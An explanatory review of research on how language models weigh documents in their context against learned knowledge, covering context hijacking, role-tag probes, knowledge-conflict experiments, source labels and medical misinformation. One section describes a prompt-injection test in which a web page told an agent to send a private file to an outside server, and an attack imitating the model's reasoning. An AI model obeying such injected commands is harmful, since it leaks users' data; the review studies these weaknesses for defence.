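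These experiments concern deference and don't test provenance-blindness, because the false sentences about capitals had no named source. The value along this direction could in principle be higher for text from the museum's own site than for an anonymous comment. Testing this would require measuring the value while changing only the source label.

### Influence without belief

A context can also change an answer without making any false claim. In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (NeurIPS 2024), Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues asked GPT-2 to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and it answered "Paris". When they put "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" before the same words, it answered "Chicago".

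The added sentence is true, and believing it gives a model no reason to change its answer. Jiang and colleagues call this effect context hijacking. They tested it on GPT-2, LLaMA-2-7B and two versions of Gemma, using a dataset of 21,919 facts, each paired with a false alternative. In one test they added "Do not think of Guam" before a question about the Eiffel Tower, where Guam was the false alternative. They counted how often the false answer became more probable than the true one. The share rose sharply after one such sentence and kept rising as they repeated it up to five times. True sentences like the Chicago one had a similar effect.

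Some models were harder to mislead than others. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma took some account of the word "not", and in the Eiffel Tower example it took a more elaborate prompt to mislead LLaMA-2-7B than GPT-2. All of these models are old, so the results don't show how often a current chatbot would make the same mistake.

An induction head could explain part of the effect. In "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago. The Eiffel Tower is in", the head would copy "Chicago" because it followed the first "in". But Jiang and colleagues could also shift answers with words merely related to the false one. Adding "France", for example, could push a model towards the false answer "French", whereas copying alone would have made "France" more probable.

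Researchers have proposed that models recall facts partly by association, and they built a simple task to show how this could work. Each token has a set of hidden yes-or-no features, such as being a capital or being French. The task is to name a missing token from a context consisting mostly of tokens that share its features. They proved that a single-layer transformer can do this with as few errors as desired if the context is long enough and contains no unrelated tokens.

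In the version they constructed for the proof, attention gives every token in the context the same weight. The score of a possible answer y then comes down to a count:

score(y) = number of context tokens closely related to y ÷ number of tokens in the context

Two tokens are "closely related" if they differ in exactly one feature. The model outputs the answer with the highest score. Suppose four of a context's six tokens are closely related to Paris and one to Chicago. Paris scores 4/6 and Chicago 1/6. If someone adds five tokens closely related to Chicago, Paris falls to 4/11 and Chicago rises to 6/11. The model then answers "Chicago", whether the added text asserts or denies that the tower is there.

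Trained versions of this small transformer worked in much the same way. Accuracy barely fell when the researchers replaced the weights that turn gathered information into an answer with those from their proof. Real language models have many layers and use word order, which this task leaves out. Jiang and colleagues say the task only partly explains context hijacking.

"Trust" is a poor description of what happens here, because trusting a source means accepting its claims, and GPT-2 moved towards an answer that the added sentence had ruled out. In the terms used earlier, this is dependence without deference. The difference matters for measuring deference, because a false document usually mentions the false answer many times along with related words, and some of the models that repeat the answer may be responding to those words and not to the claim. A researcher could add a control in which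 the museum's page says that it does *not* close at 8 pm. If the model answers 8 pm with both pages, that answer is no evidence that it accepts what it reads.

### How the model registers who is speaking

Developers train models to give some role tags priority over others, but this training can work reliably only if the model keeps track of which tag a passage is in. Ye and colleagues used what they call role probes to test whether models do this.

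A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from the model's hidden states. Ordinary conversations are poor training data for a probe meant to detect tags, because text inside user tags usually also sounds like a user wrote it, and the probe could learn the style instead of the tag. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and put every passage inside each of five tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. This kept the words identical across tags, and random filler text evened out the passages' positions.

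A linear classifier, or probe, was trained for each layer. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a token's hidden state for each role and converts the sums into probabilities. The probes did well on new passages of web text, so the tag can be detected from the hidden state even when the text itself doesn't sound like any particular role.

The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The style of the model's reasoning almost completely outweighed the tags in the probes' results. With the correct tags in place, the probes gave the reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. This fell to 83% when the researchers removed all the tags. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, it was 85% again, and the reasoning had only a 2% probability of being user text.

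One conversation isn't much evidence, so the test was repeated with 200 real conversations and four open models. This time, user messages were moved into tool tags, where a command hidden in a web page would appear. If the models relied on the tags, the user score would drop to about zero.

| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
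| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Text in the assistant's style was even harder to relabel, keeping an assistant score of 85% to 98% inside tool tags. For system instructions, position mattered more than style. The system score fell steadily with a token's distance from the start of the context, and inserting system tags made no difference.

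Ye and colleagues call this role confusion and conclude that a model can't distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that actually has that role. Their figures don't quite support so strong a claim. Moving user messages into tool tags lowered the user score by 3 to 12 percentage points, so the tags had some effect. The hidden state might also carry the true tag in a form that these probes miss. A probe trained to distinguish identical user messages in user tags and in tool tags would better test whether that information is gone. The experiment does show that style strongly affects the same part of the hidden state that the tags affect.

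Ye and colleagues also tested whether role confusion predicts obedience. In 1,000 trials, they asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied and sometimes claimed that the user had written the command. The researchers measured the user score of the command alone, before the agent responded. The agent sent the file in 2% of trials in the lowest band of scores and 70% of trials in the highest.

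Even among trials where the surrounding text claimed to come from the user, higher scores were associated with more successful attacks, so the score didn't just reflect whether the text made that claim. The paper also introduces an attack that imitates a model's own reasoning. Its success rate fell from 61% to 10% when the researchers reworded the imitation in a plainer style.

These results show that wording affects obedience and that the role score predicts it, but not that the confused role causes the agent to obey. Text that claims to come from the user might raise the score and separately make the command seem more legitimate. To test the causal link, researchers would have to change the role representation while keeping the words the same, as Minder and colleagues did for reliance on the context. If pushing the hidden state away from "user" made the agent ignore the command, the evidence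 that role confusion causes obedience would be much stronger.

Ye and colleagues report scores from the middle of each model, and a different layer would give different figures. This matters less because they also plotted the scores for every layer, and the tags did not become the main influence again at any of them. The narrow range of models is a bigger limitation. The probes need access to hidden states, so the researchers could use them only on open models, and they chose four with between 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The trials with the private file used just one. The studies of context heads and memory heads used even smaller models, with at most 13 billion parameters. Outsiders can't run these tests on the closed models behind the most widely used chatbots.

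The probes also treat everything in a tool tag as one category. They can help show whether a model mistakes text from a web page for a message from its user, but not whether it distinguishes the museum's own site from an anonymous forum when a search returns both.

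## Experiments that set a document against what the model learned

Outsiders can't look inside closed models, but they can compare a model's answers with and without a document. In most experiments on deference, the document contradicts the answer the model gave without it. The model can then repeat the document's answer, keep its own or give a third.

Whether a model follows the document or what it learned in training depends heavily on the experiment's design, such as how well written the document is and whether the prompt tells the model which source to use. At first, researchers who handled these details differently reached opposite conclusions about whether models believe what they read.

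### Swapped names

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered questions and used software to replace every mention of the answer with another name, usually of the same kind. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

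The tests used versions of T5, an older Google model that is not a chatbot. The researchers trained one version to answer questions from passages in a dataset called Natural Questions, and another on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. After the swap, the Natural Questions version gave its original answer up to 20% of the time, and the NewsQA version up to 75%. The Natural Questions version rarely gave the swapped-in name more than half the time, and many of its answers matched neither name. For example, when an altered passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", the model answered "the oiled bird".

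Longpre and colleagues summarised their results with a memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + swapped-in answers)

Suppose a model keeps its original answer on 20 of 100 questions, gives the swapped-in name on 50 and answers something else on 30. Its ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The ratio leaves out the other 30 answers, so a low ratio doesn't prove that a model usually follows the document.

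For the model trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 27% on test questions whose answers had also appeared in its training questions, and 1.5% on test questions whose answers had not. The researchers had selected questions that the model answered correctly when given the original passage, so it may never have learned answers to the second group.

On familiar questions, the ratio rose from below 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights. Training on less relevant passages also raised it, presumably because those passages often lacked the answer, which taught the model to ignore them. Adding altered passages to the training data reduced the ratio on familiar test questions from 27% to 2%. The models' reliance on memorized answers therefore came largely from how they had learned to use passages.

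### Fluent passages

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that swapped names were too easy to spot. In their example, "London" replaced "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the United States, but the sentence still mentioned the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C."

The researchers had ChatGPT write the contradicting passages from scratch. They first asked each of eight models a question without a document and had it write down the background to its answer. They then chose a different answer and told ChatGPT to make up evidence for it. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background passage, since its learned answer was evidently not firm.

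The models mostly kept their answers when the contradicting text was made by swapping names, but mostly switched when they read a fluent passage. When the context held only two passages, both contradicting the model's answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. The highest ratio among the eight models was 15.8%, for Google's PaLM 2.

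This accounts for much of the early disagreement, but the new passages differed from the old ones in more than coherence. One of them gave Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and claimed that the French government's website listed it. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of citing an authority from the effect of coherent writing. The prompts also told the models to answer from the evidence, so a model that switched may have been following instructions.

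Many of the learned answers were wrong. Without a document, the eight models answered between 24% and 51% of the PopQA questions correctly. In one case, a model answered that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, and the contradicting passage gave the correct name, Otto Preminger. A low memorization ratio therefore reflects both passages that misled a model and passages that corrected one.

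Xie and colleagues then gave the models two passages, one supporting the learned answer and one contradicting it. The memorization ratio rose to 43% for ChatGPT and to more than 60% for GPT-4, which reached 80% on the most popular subjects. The researchers called this confirmation bias, but preferring the learned answer isn't necessarily a fault here. By Bayes' rule, two opposing passages that are independent and equally reliable cancel out, so the model should keep the odds it started with. A model with firm learned knowledge should therefore nearly always keep its answer, and ChatGPT's 43% looks too low.

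When the researchers replaced the contradicting passage with just its answer, ChatGPT chose that answer 19% of the time, compared with 57% when it saw the full passage. Doing the same to the supporting passage made almost no difference.

According to *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024), Chen and colleagues gave models several passages from a search system that reliably found relevant ones, and the models relied almost entirely on the passages. This 2022 finding complicates the early picture of models that held to what they had learned even when a document contradicted it.

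### How wrong a claim has to be

A page that gives a museum's closing time as 3 am should influence a model's answer less than one that gives it as 8 pm. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether models make this distinction in *ClashEval*. They collected 1,294 questions on drug dosages, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answers in the documents by varying amounts. For dosages, the altered values ranged from a tenth of the true dose to ten times it.

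One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It changed its answer to match documents that gave 30 or 45 mg, but it still answered 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Names followed a similar pattern. When the document changed the name of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya to "Sandra Gumulya", GPT-4o gave the changed name. When the document gave "Sandy Bubbleyumya", it answered "Sandy Gumulya". Without a document it had named someone else, so it had apparently worked out the right name from the garbled one.

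Across the dataset, models followed a document less often the further its claim was from their own answer, and more often when they had given their own answer a low probability. Both tendencies are in the direction Bayes' rule implies. But they offer little protection against a modest error, such as a dose that is 50% too high, which is much harder for a reader to notice than one that is ten times too high.

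Unlike the earlier experiments, this one also counted how often models accepted a correct document when their own answer was wrong:

| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Followed a right document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
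| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Only the two OpenAI models abandoned correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, though the paper's abstract gives that rate for models in general. None of the six models scored the same in both columns, as a model that accepted every document would. Claude Opus came closest to what a user would want, since it accepted nearly as many corrections as GPT-4o but about half as many errors. The percentages in the first column also depend on the mix of errors, and would have been higher if the test had left out the absurd ones.

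### One false sentence and five newer models

In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata ran a similar experiment on two open models (DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) and three closed ones (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The experiment used 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views, which ranged from 27 to 492,490. Each contradicting document was a single sentence giving a wrong answer of the right type, such as another director's name.

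One question asked who directed *Supercock*, an obscure film by Gus Trikonis. The experiment had six conditions, and for a model that knows the answer they would work as follows:

1. The model receives the bare question and answers "Gus Trikonis".
2. The model receives a sentence naming David Nutter as the director, followed by the question.
3. One message reminds the model that it said "Gus Trikonis", then gives the false sentence and the question.
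4. The question and the model's answer appear as an earlier exchange. The user then writes that a new source disagrees, gives the false sentence and asks again.
5. The prompt tells the model to use only the document, which consists of the false sentence.
6. The prompt warns that the document may contain errors and tells the model to use its own knowledge.

The last two conditions used a subset of 100 questions. With the instruction to use only the document, all five models followed it 100% of the time. The other rates were:

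| Model | False sentence alone | Reminder in the same message | Own answer earlier in the conversation | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

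When given only the false sentence, most models followed it almost regardless of how well known the subject was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on every question about the least popular subjects and on 98.7% of those about the most popular. Llama 4 Maverick was the exception, with its rate falling from 94.7% to 72.0%.

A subject's popularity mattered much more once the model's own answer was in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then followed the false sentence on 95.3% of questions about the least popular subjects and 71.7% of those about the most popular. The rate fell from 94.6% to 71.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 84.6% to 53.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, but barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a statistical model fitted to these answers, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of page views cut the odds of following the sentence by 31% to 40%, although the result for Gemini depended on how the analysis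 treated unclear answers.

This is probably because models saw facts about popular subjects more often in training and so learned them more firmly. Jeripity Venkata also tested whether it mattered how often editors had revised a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and found no effect after accounting for popularity. But the revision counts cover the whole entry, so they are a poor guide to whether the particular fact was in dispute.

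The effect of stating an answer first is harder to interpret. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference between the third and fourth conditions to the structure of the conversation, because the model's answer appears as its own words in one and as the user's report in the other. But only the fourth condition told the model that a new source disagreed, and drawing attention to the conflict may itself have made the model more careful. A fairer comparison would use the same wording in both. DeepSeek's low rate of 53.4% overstates its resistance, since another 25.5% of its answers matched neither the false sentence nor its earlier answer.

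Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so on many questions the false sentence contradicted an answer that was already wrong. The context-following rate defined earlier would exclude these questions. For the reminder condition, the paper also reports rates for just the questions each model had answered correctly. Llama's rate on those was 56.6%, compared with 70.0% overall, but the rates for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini were within about one percentage point of their overall figures. Weak knowledge therefore doesn't explain why those three models deferred so often in that condition.

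Like the prompts about capitals, the false sentence has no named source, so the experiment can't test whether the model ignores where a claim comes from. The sentence also appears in the user's own message. A user who writes that David Nutter directed a film and then asks who directed it could be correcting the model or setting a reading exercise, and repeating the name would be reasonable in either case. The 99% rate is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would treat a page it found in a web search.

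The preprint, which has a single author, also contains errors outside its results. Its discussion reports that GPT-5.5, after stating its own answer, followed the false sentence 94.6% of the time for well-known facts, but its results table gives 71.0% for those facts and 94.6% for the least popular subjects. The preprint cites Longpre and colleagues as finding that seven models ignored the document 47% of the time, but their text gives two maximums, 20% and 75%. One contradiction it tries to resolve is between a paper by Xie and colleagues and one it attributes to Augenstein and colleagues, but its bibliography gives the second paper the first one's identifier. These mistakes weaken the preprint's account of earlier research more than they weaken its measurements.

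### Instructions about which source to use

In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, telling models to use their learned knowledge reduced their deference to a false sentence more than anything else tested, except for DeepSeek, which resisted more after stating its own answer. With the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped repeating the sentence. It therefore had not displaced what they knew, even though they repeated it at very high rates without the instruction.

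Those rates leave out answers that matched neither source. Over all 100 questions, the share on which a model followed the false sentence ranged from 5% (Claude and GPT-5.5) to 63% (DeepSeek). The two sets of figures imply that Claude gave some other answer on about 34 questions and Gemini on about 49. So the instruction stopped the models from repeating the false sentence much more reliably than it got them to give a recognisable learned answer. As an example, the paper reports that Claude answers "Gus Trikonis" 92.4% of the time, but that figure covers the whole set of questions and excludes these other answers.

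In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that a similar instruction can work much less well. They identified answers that each model gave consistently across several wordings of a question, then paired them with passages that supported the answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For a model that attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, a plausible alternative would be the pull of Mars's gravity, and an absurd one would be a dance party.

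When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to rely only on its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with passages that agreed with what it had learned, 33.7% with plausible contradictions, and 71.8% with absurd ones. The five smaller open models also did worse when passages contradicted what they had learned. Stronger wording of the instruction changed the scores but not the ranking of the three kinds of passage.

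Several differences could explain why GPT-5.2 did so much worse here than GPT-5.5 did with a false sentence. Sun and colleagues used whole passages and chose questions with two or more acceptable answers, on which real sources disagree. A well-written passage about a disputed question is good evidence, unlike a bare sentence about a film's director. GPT-5.2 also lost credit whenever it moved away from its original view, even if the passage's answer was equally defensible. Its score of 33.7% is a useful measure of how well it follows the instruction, but it doesn't mean the model ended up believing something false two-thirds of the time.

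Models also had trouble with the opposite instruction, to answer only from the passage. When Sun and colleagues gave them this instruction, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its learned answer. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with what it had learned. The contradictions hardly affected how well models copied a sentence out of the passage, which requires almost no knowledge.

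Learned knowledge also influenced a model that was grading other models' answers. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check whether answers matched a reference. In one case, a passage recommended treating a toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil, and the reference answer to whether home treatment was possible was "Yes". GPT-4o marked a matching answer as incorrect because the advice was dangerous, which it would not have done if it accepted everything in its context. On 50 examples, its agreement with a human grader was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between two humans.

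### Passages that contradict nothing

A document can also keep a model from using what it learned even when the two don't conflict. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) first checked which facts each of six models knew, then asked about those facts with passages that contradicted them, added a missing piece of information or were irrelevant. All three kinds of passage made the models less likely to use their learned knowledge. On science questions, the models disregarded it in more than 60% of cases.

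The irrelevant passages were still somewhat related to the question. A question about someone's occupation, for instance, came with information about occupations. Jeripity Venkata goes beyond what Cheng and colleagues reported, both by illustrating the finding with a passage on medieval poetry placed before a question about *The Dark Knight* and by applying the 60% figure to all three kinds of knowledge in the study.

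Their experiments with missing information show the effect most clearly. For example, a passage might say that a character named Z-man was born on Earth, and the question might ask for the shape of his home planet. The model needs the passage for the planet and its own knowledge for the shape. On similar questions about invented species, the models could answer "unknown". Llama 3.1-70B did so 24% of the time with no passage and 63% with a helpful one, while GPT-4o's rate rose from 36% to 60%. When the prompt said that the information was insufficient and told the models to use their own knowledge as well, Llama's rate fell to 24% and GPT-4o's to 27%. Of the six models tested, only OpenAI's o1 answered "unknown" less often with the passage than without it.

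A model is sometimes right to set its knowledge aside. Xie and colleagues told ChatGPT to answer from the evidence, then gave it one irrelevant passage and no relevant one. It chose "uncertain" 72% of the time, which was correct under that instruction, and its learned answer only 10% of the time. Llama 2-7B failed much more clearly, because 92% of the time it gave an answer taken from the irrelevant passage despite having the same instruction.

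Models still use some of their learned knowledge when they have a document. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models up to 50 true statements from a Wikipedia article and asked them to describe its subject. With 30 or more statements, about two-thirds of the sentences in their answers came from the context. The rest were additions, such as GPT-4o's statement that a Boeing 717 can carry up to 117 passengers. The request began "With this information", which gave the models some reason to favor the statements.

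### From invented documents to real ones

Most of the contradicting documents in these experiments were artificial. Researchers changed an answer in a document or had a model argue for a false answer, and they often supplied only one document at a time. A real search returns several pages, which may be long, be only partly relevant and contradict one another.

Models can defer less to a document when the context contains more text. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each question, GPT-4o and Claude Opus adopted fewer false claims, though they also gave fewer correct answers overall. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) reports that when the text contradicted what models built for long contexts had learned, they relied more on their learned knowledge as the context grew. These models also had trouble finding the contradicting answer in the text, so they may have missed it more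 often than they rejected it.

Results from synthetic documents don't reliably carry over to real ones, according to work by Hagström and colleagues that both Jeripity Venkata and Sun and colleagues cite. In an example Jeripity Venkata gives, assertive wording made models follow a document more often in controlled tests, but in real documents it had almost no correlation with whether they used the text. A model that is easily swayed by confident prose in the laboratory might therefore not be especially sensitive to it on the web.

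According to Sun and colleagues, Kortukov and colleagues found in 2024 that models given real documents corrected their wrong answers more reliably than synthetic tests had suggested. But if a document mentioned a model's original wrong answer, even in passing, the model was more likely to keep it.

That result suggests that some of the resistance in the earlier experiments may have come from other parts of the context rather than from learned knowledge. In each case, the context contained something that favored the learned answer. The passage still mentioned the Washington Monument after "London" replaced the capital's name. The models Xie and colleagues tested kept their answers much more often when a second passage supported those answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 resisted more when their own answers were already in the conversation. The context can't explain all of the resistance,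 because models still resisted more on popular facts than on obscure ones when the conversation had the same form.

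## Experiments on source labels, tone and repetition

The experiments in the previous section never changed only the source of a claim, so they didn't test whether models ignore where a claim comes from. Other researchers have since varied the source directly, and have run similar tests on tone and on how often a claim appears.

### Two records that disagree

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave models two records that disagreed about one fact, each credited to a different source. The people, buildings and products in the records were fictional, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. In one example, the model has to choose between two dates of birth for a woman called Sarah Kim. The two tables describing her differ only in that date, which is in October 1986 in table A and August 1987 in table B.

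The researchers made 7,440 of these pairs from 373 fictional entities. They also invented the sources, which included government offices such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, local newspapers, private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. The source's name appeared in the line above each table. They tested 13 open models from four families, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion weights. They showed every pair in both orders because many models favor a particular position.

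Their measure compares the probability of table A's answer with and without the sources:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a 55% probability when neither table has a source. When the 1986 table is from the civil registry and the 1987 table is from a social media user, the probability rises to 75%. The source preference is 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points in favor of the registry. In terms of Bayes' rule, adding the two sources multiplied the odds of 1986 by about 2.5, from 55:45 to 75:25. Subtracting the original 55% removes any preference the model already had for one date or one position. A positive score doesn't necessarily mean that the model's answer changed, since a rise from 20% to 40% would also count as 20 points.

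All 13 models favored a record from any kind of source over one marked "No source available". When both records had sources, the overall ranking put government first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above private individuals and social media users.

The models also favored popular sources, such as newspapers with a high circulation and social media users with many followers. To check that the models weren't just responding to large numbers, Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. Academic titles, age, gender and whether a newspaper was local had only weak effects.

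Some of these preferences depended on the prompt, which told the models that the tables came "from sources". When the researchers removed this phrase and the "No source available" notes, nearly all the models still favored institutions over tables with no source, but less strongly. Naming a private individual or a social media user now had mixed effects. Some models may therefore have penalized the "No source available" label more than they rewarded the named source.

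The researchers also added a third answer, "Can't be answered". This is the right choice when neither table has a source, but most models rarely took it. With sources named, seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, and only Qwen2.5-14B gave it more than half. Most models used this option about as often whether or not the sources were named. Adding it did not change how 11 of the 13 models ranked the sources.

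The source a model says is more credible does not reliably predict how it will answer. The researchers asked the 13 models which source they found more credible in 15 kinds of comparison, for a total of 195 cases. In 139 cases, the model stated a stronger preference for the same kind of source that its answers favoured. Its stated preference contradicted its answers in another 38. The models also agreed with one another more in their stated preferences than in their answers. This is some evidence that models can judge sources better than they use those judgments. *Learn2Discern* was also built to test this distinction.

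### Names that anyone can type

The Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights doesn't exist, but models still favored its records. They can't have learned that this office is accurate, so they must have been responding to what its name suggests. This is sensible if the name is genuine, because a civil registry is more likely than a stranger on social media to have someone's correct date of birth.

But anyone who can write to that part of the context can type the registry's name, just as they can forge an "official site" line, and a model that reads only the text cannot check whether the registry is the real source.

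The models in this experiment therefore respond to the source named in the text, which doesn't mean they can detect where the text actually came from. Following the names should make answers more accurate when the names are correct, but if an attacker chooses them, a model that ignored names completely would be harder to mislead this way.

The experiment also provides little evidence about deference, because the models had not learned an answer that the source could override. Both dates were equally plausible, so the source was almost the only basis for choosing between them. A source's name might have much less effect on a question that the model can already answer.

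### Prestigious labels on false claims

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested source labels on facts that models already knew. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They then added text favoring a wrong answer and credited it to a source of low credibility (such as a friend), medium (a blog) or high (an academic paper or a famous news outlet). Some of this text consisted of true statements about the right answer, with the name of the wrong one swapped in.

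Qwen3-30B, the model examined most closely, answered correctly less often when misleading text was labeled as coming from a medium- or high-credibility source rather than a low-credibility one. Its deference depended on the label, so it was not provenance-blind on this test by the definition used earlier.

Interfering text reduced accuracy less when the model reliably answered related questions. Xu and colleagues ranked the questions by how reliably each model answered related ones, and compared the top and bottom 35%. Across four models, one piece of interfering text reduced accuracy by 12% to 15% in the top group and by 19% to 24% in the bottom group. Deference to the text doesn't explain the whole drop, because some of the added text contained only true statements about the wrong answer. As in the experiments on context hijacking, those statements could change an answer without contradicting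 anything the model had learned.

In a pilot test, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8% on 995 questions. In the main tests of source credibility, the same model still got 75% right on the worst-supported facts and 85% on the best-supported. The pilot is better evidence of how much interference can reduce accuracy than of its usual effect.

Reasoning before answering sometimes made the problem worse. On Qwen3's best-supported facts, the accuracy loss in the source test grew from 14.6% to 33.9% when the model reasoned first. Asking it to reconsider its answer in a second turn reduced the loss to 9.8%. Longer reasoning may not make a model less susceptible to a prestigious label, since the model may devote some of that reasoning to the misleading text.

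In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar, Sorin and colleagues examined a more realistic risk by inserting one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. In an example from HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the false recommendation for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus was to "drink cold milk". According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers also used false claims from social media and 300 invented cases that doctors had checked, and tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the lead researchers' hospital system, gives smaller totals of nine models and just over a million prompts.

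Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the tested models accepted false claims in discharge notes more often than false claims on social media. HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) puts the error rate for the notes at 47%. But the notes and the posts differed in more than their apparent source. The researchers wrote the false recommendations in the notes, whereas the social media claims were already in circulation, so the models' training data may have included debunkings of some of them. A discharge note also surrounds one false line with accurate medical detail. A researcher would have to put the same false advice in both places to isolate the effect of the source.

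In *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, researchers also reworded false claims to include common fallacies, such as an appeal to popularity or to authority. They report that most fallacies made models less likely to accept a claim, but that appeals to authority made them more likely to. HealthExec quotes Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, as saying that "what matters is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". His statement is too strong as a general rule, because models in the earlier *ClashEval* experiment followed a wrong drug dose less often the further it was from their own answer.

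### Labels with no bearing on accuracy

A model may also respond to a label that doesn't indicate how reliable the text is. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements on political, social and health topics. Each model rated every statement with no author named and under nine attributions, including "a person from China" and the name of another AI model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

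When no author was named, average agreement was above 90%, whichever model judged the statements and whichever had written them. Attributing the same statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. The largest drop, about 6 points, was in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. On international politics, its agreement fell by about 24 points and Grok 2's by about 14, compared with under 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

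One statement argued that Taiwan is a sovereign state. DeepSeek's agreement was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek explained that someone from China should be expected to support the One-China principle. The author's nationality doesn't make the argument any better or worse, so ignoring the label would have been better here. The effect also varied by topic. For statements about the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more when the author was described as Chinese and slightly less when the author was described as American.

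Germani and Spitale measured how much models agreed with opinions, so their results don't show how often a model would repeat a false claim because of the author's nationality. They do show that a model's sensitivity to sources can reflect prejudice as well as good judgment.

### Relevance and signs of reliability

An earlier experiment seems at first to contradict the finding that models favor reputable sources. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages that disagreed about contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and told it to answer using only that text. They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones, showing each pair in both orders. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these trials in which the model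 gave that paragraph's answer.

The researchers then edited the "yes" paragraphs and checked whether their win rates changed. Some edits added features that people associate with reliability, such as scientific references, more information or a more objective tone. Others made a paragraph more obviously relevant, for instance by adding an opening statement that it was about the question. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end.

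Compared with the control, adding signs of reliability had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. The edits for relevance raised it substantially, even though most of them changed less of the text. Among unedited paragraphs, similarity to the question also predicted the win rate for every model except GPT-4, while ease of reading did not. If the same held for the museum's hours, a page that opened by repeating the visitor's question could beat a better page that didn't.

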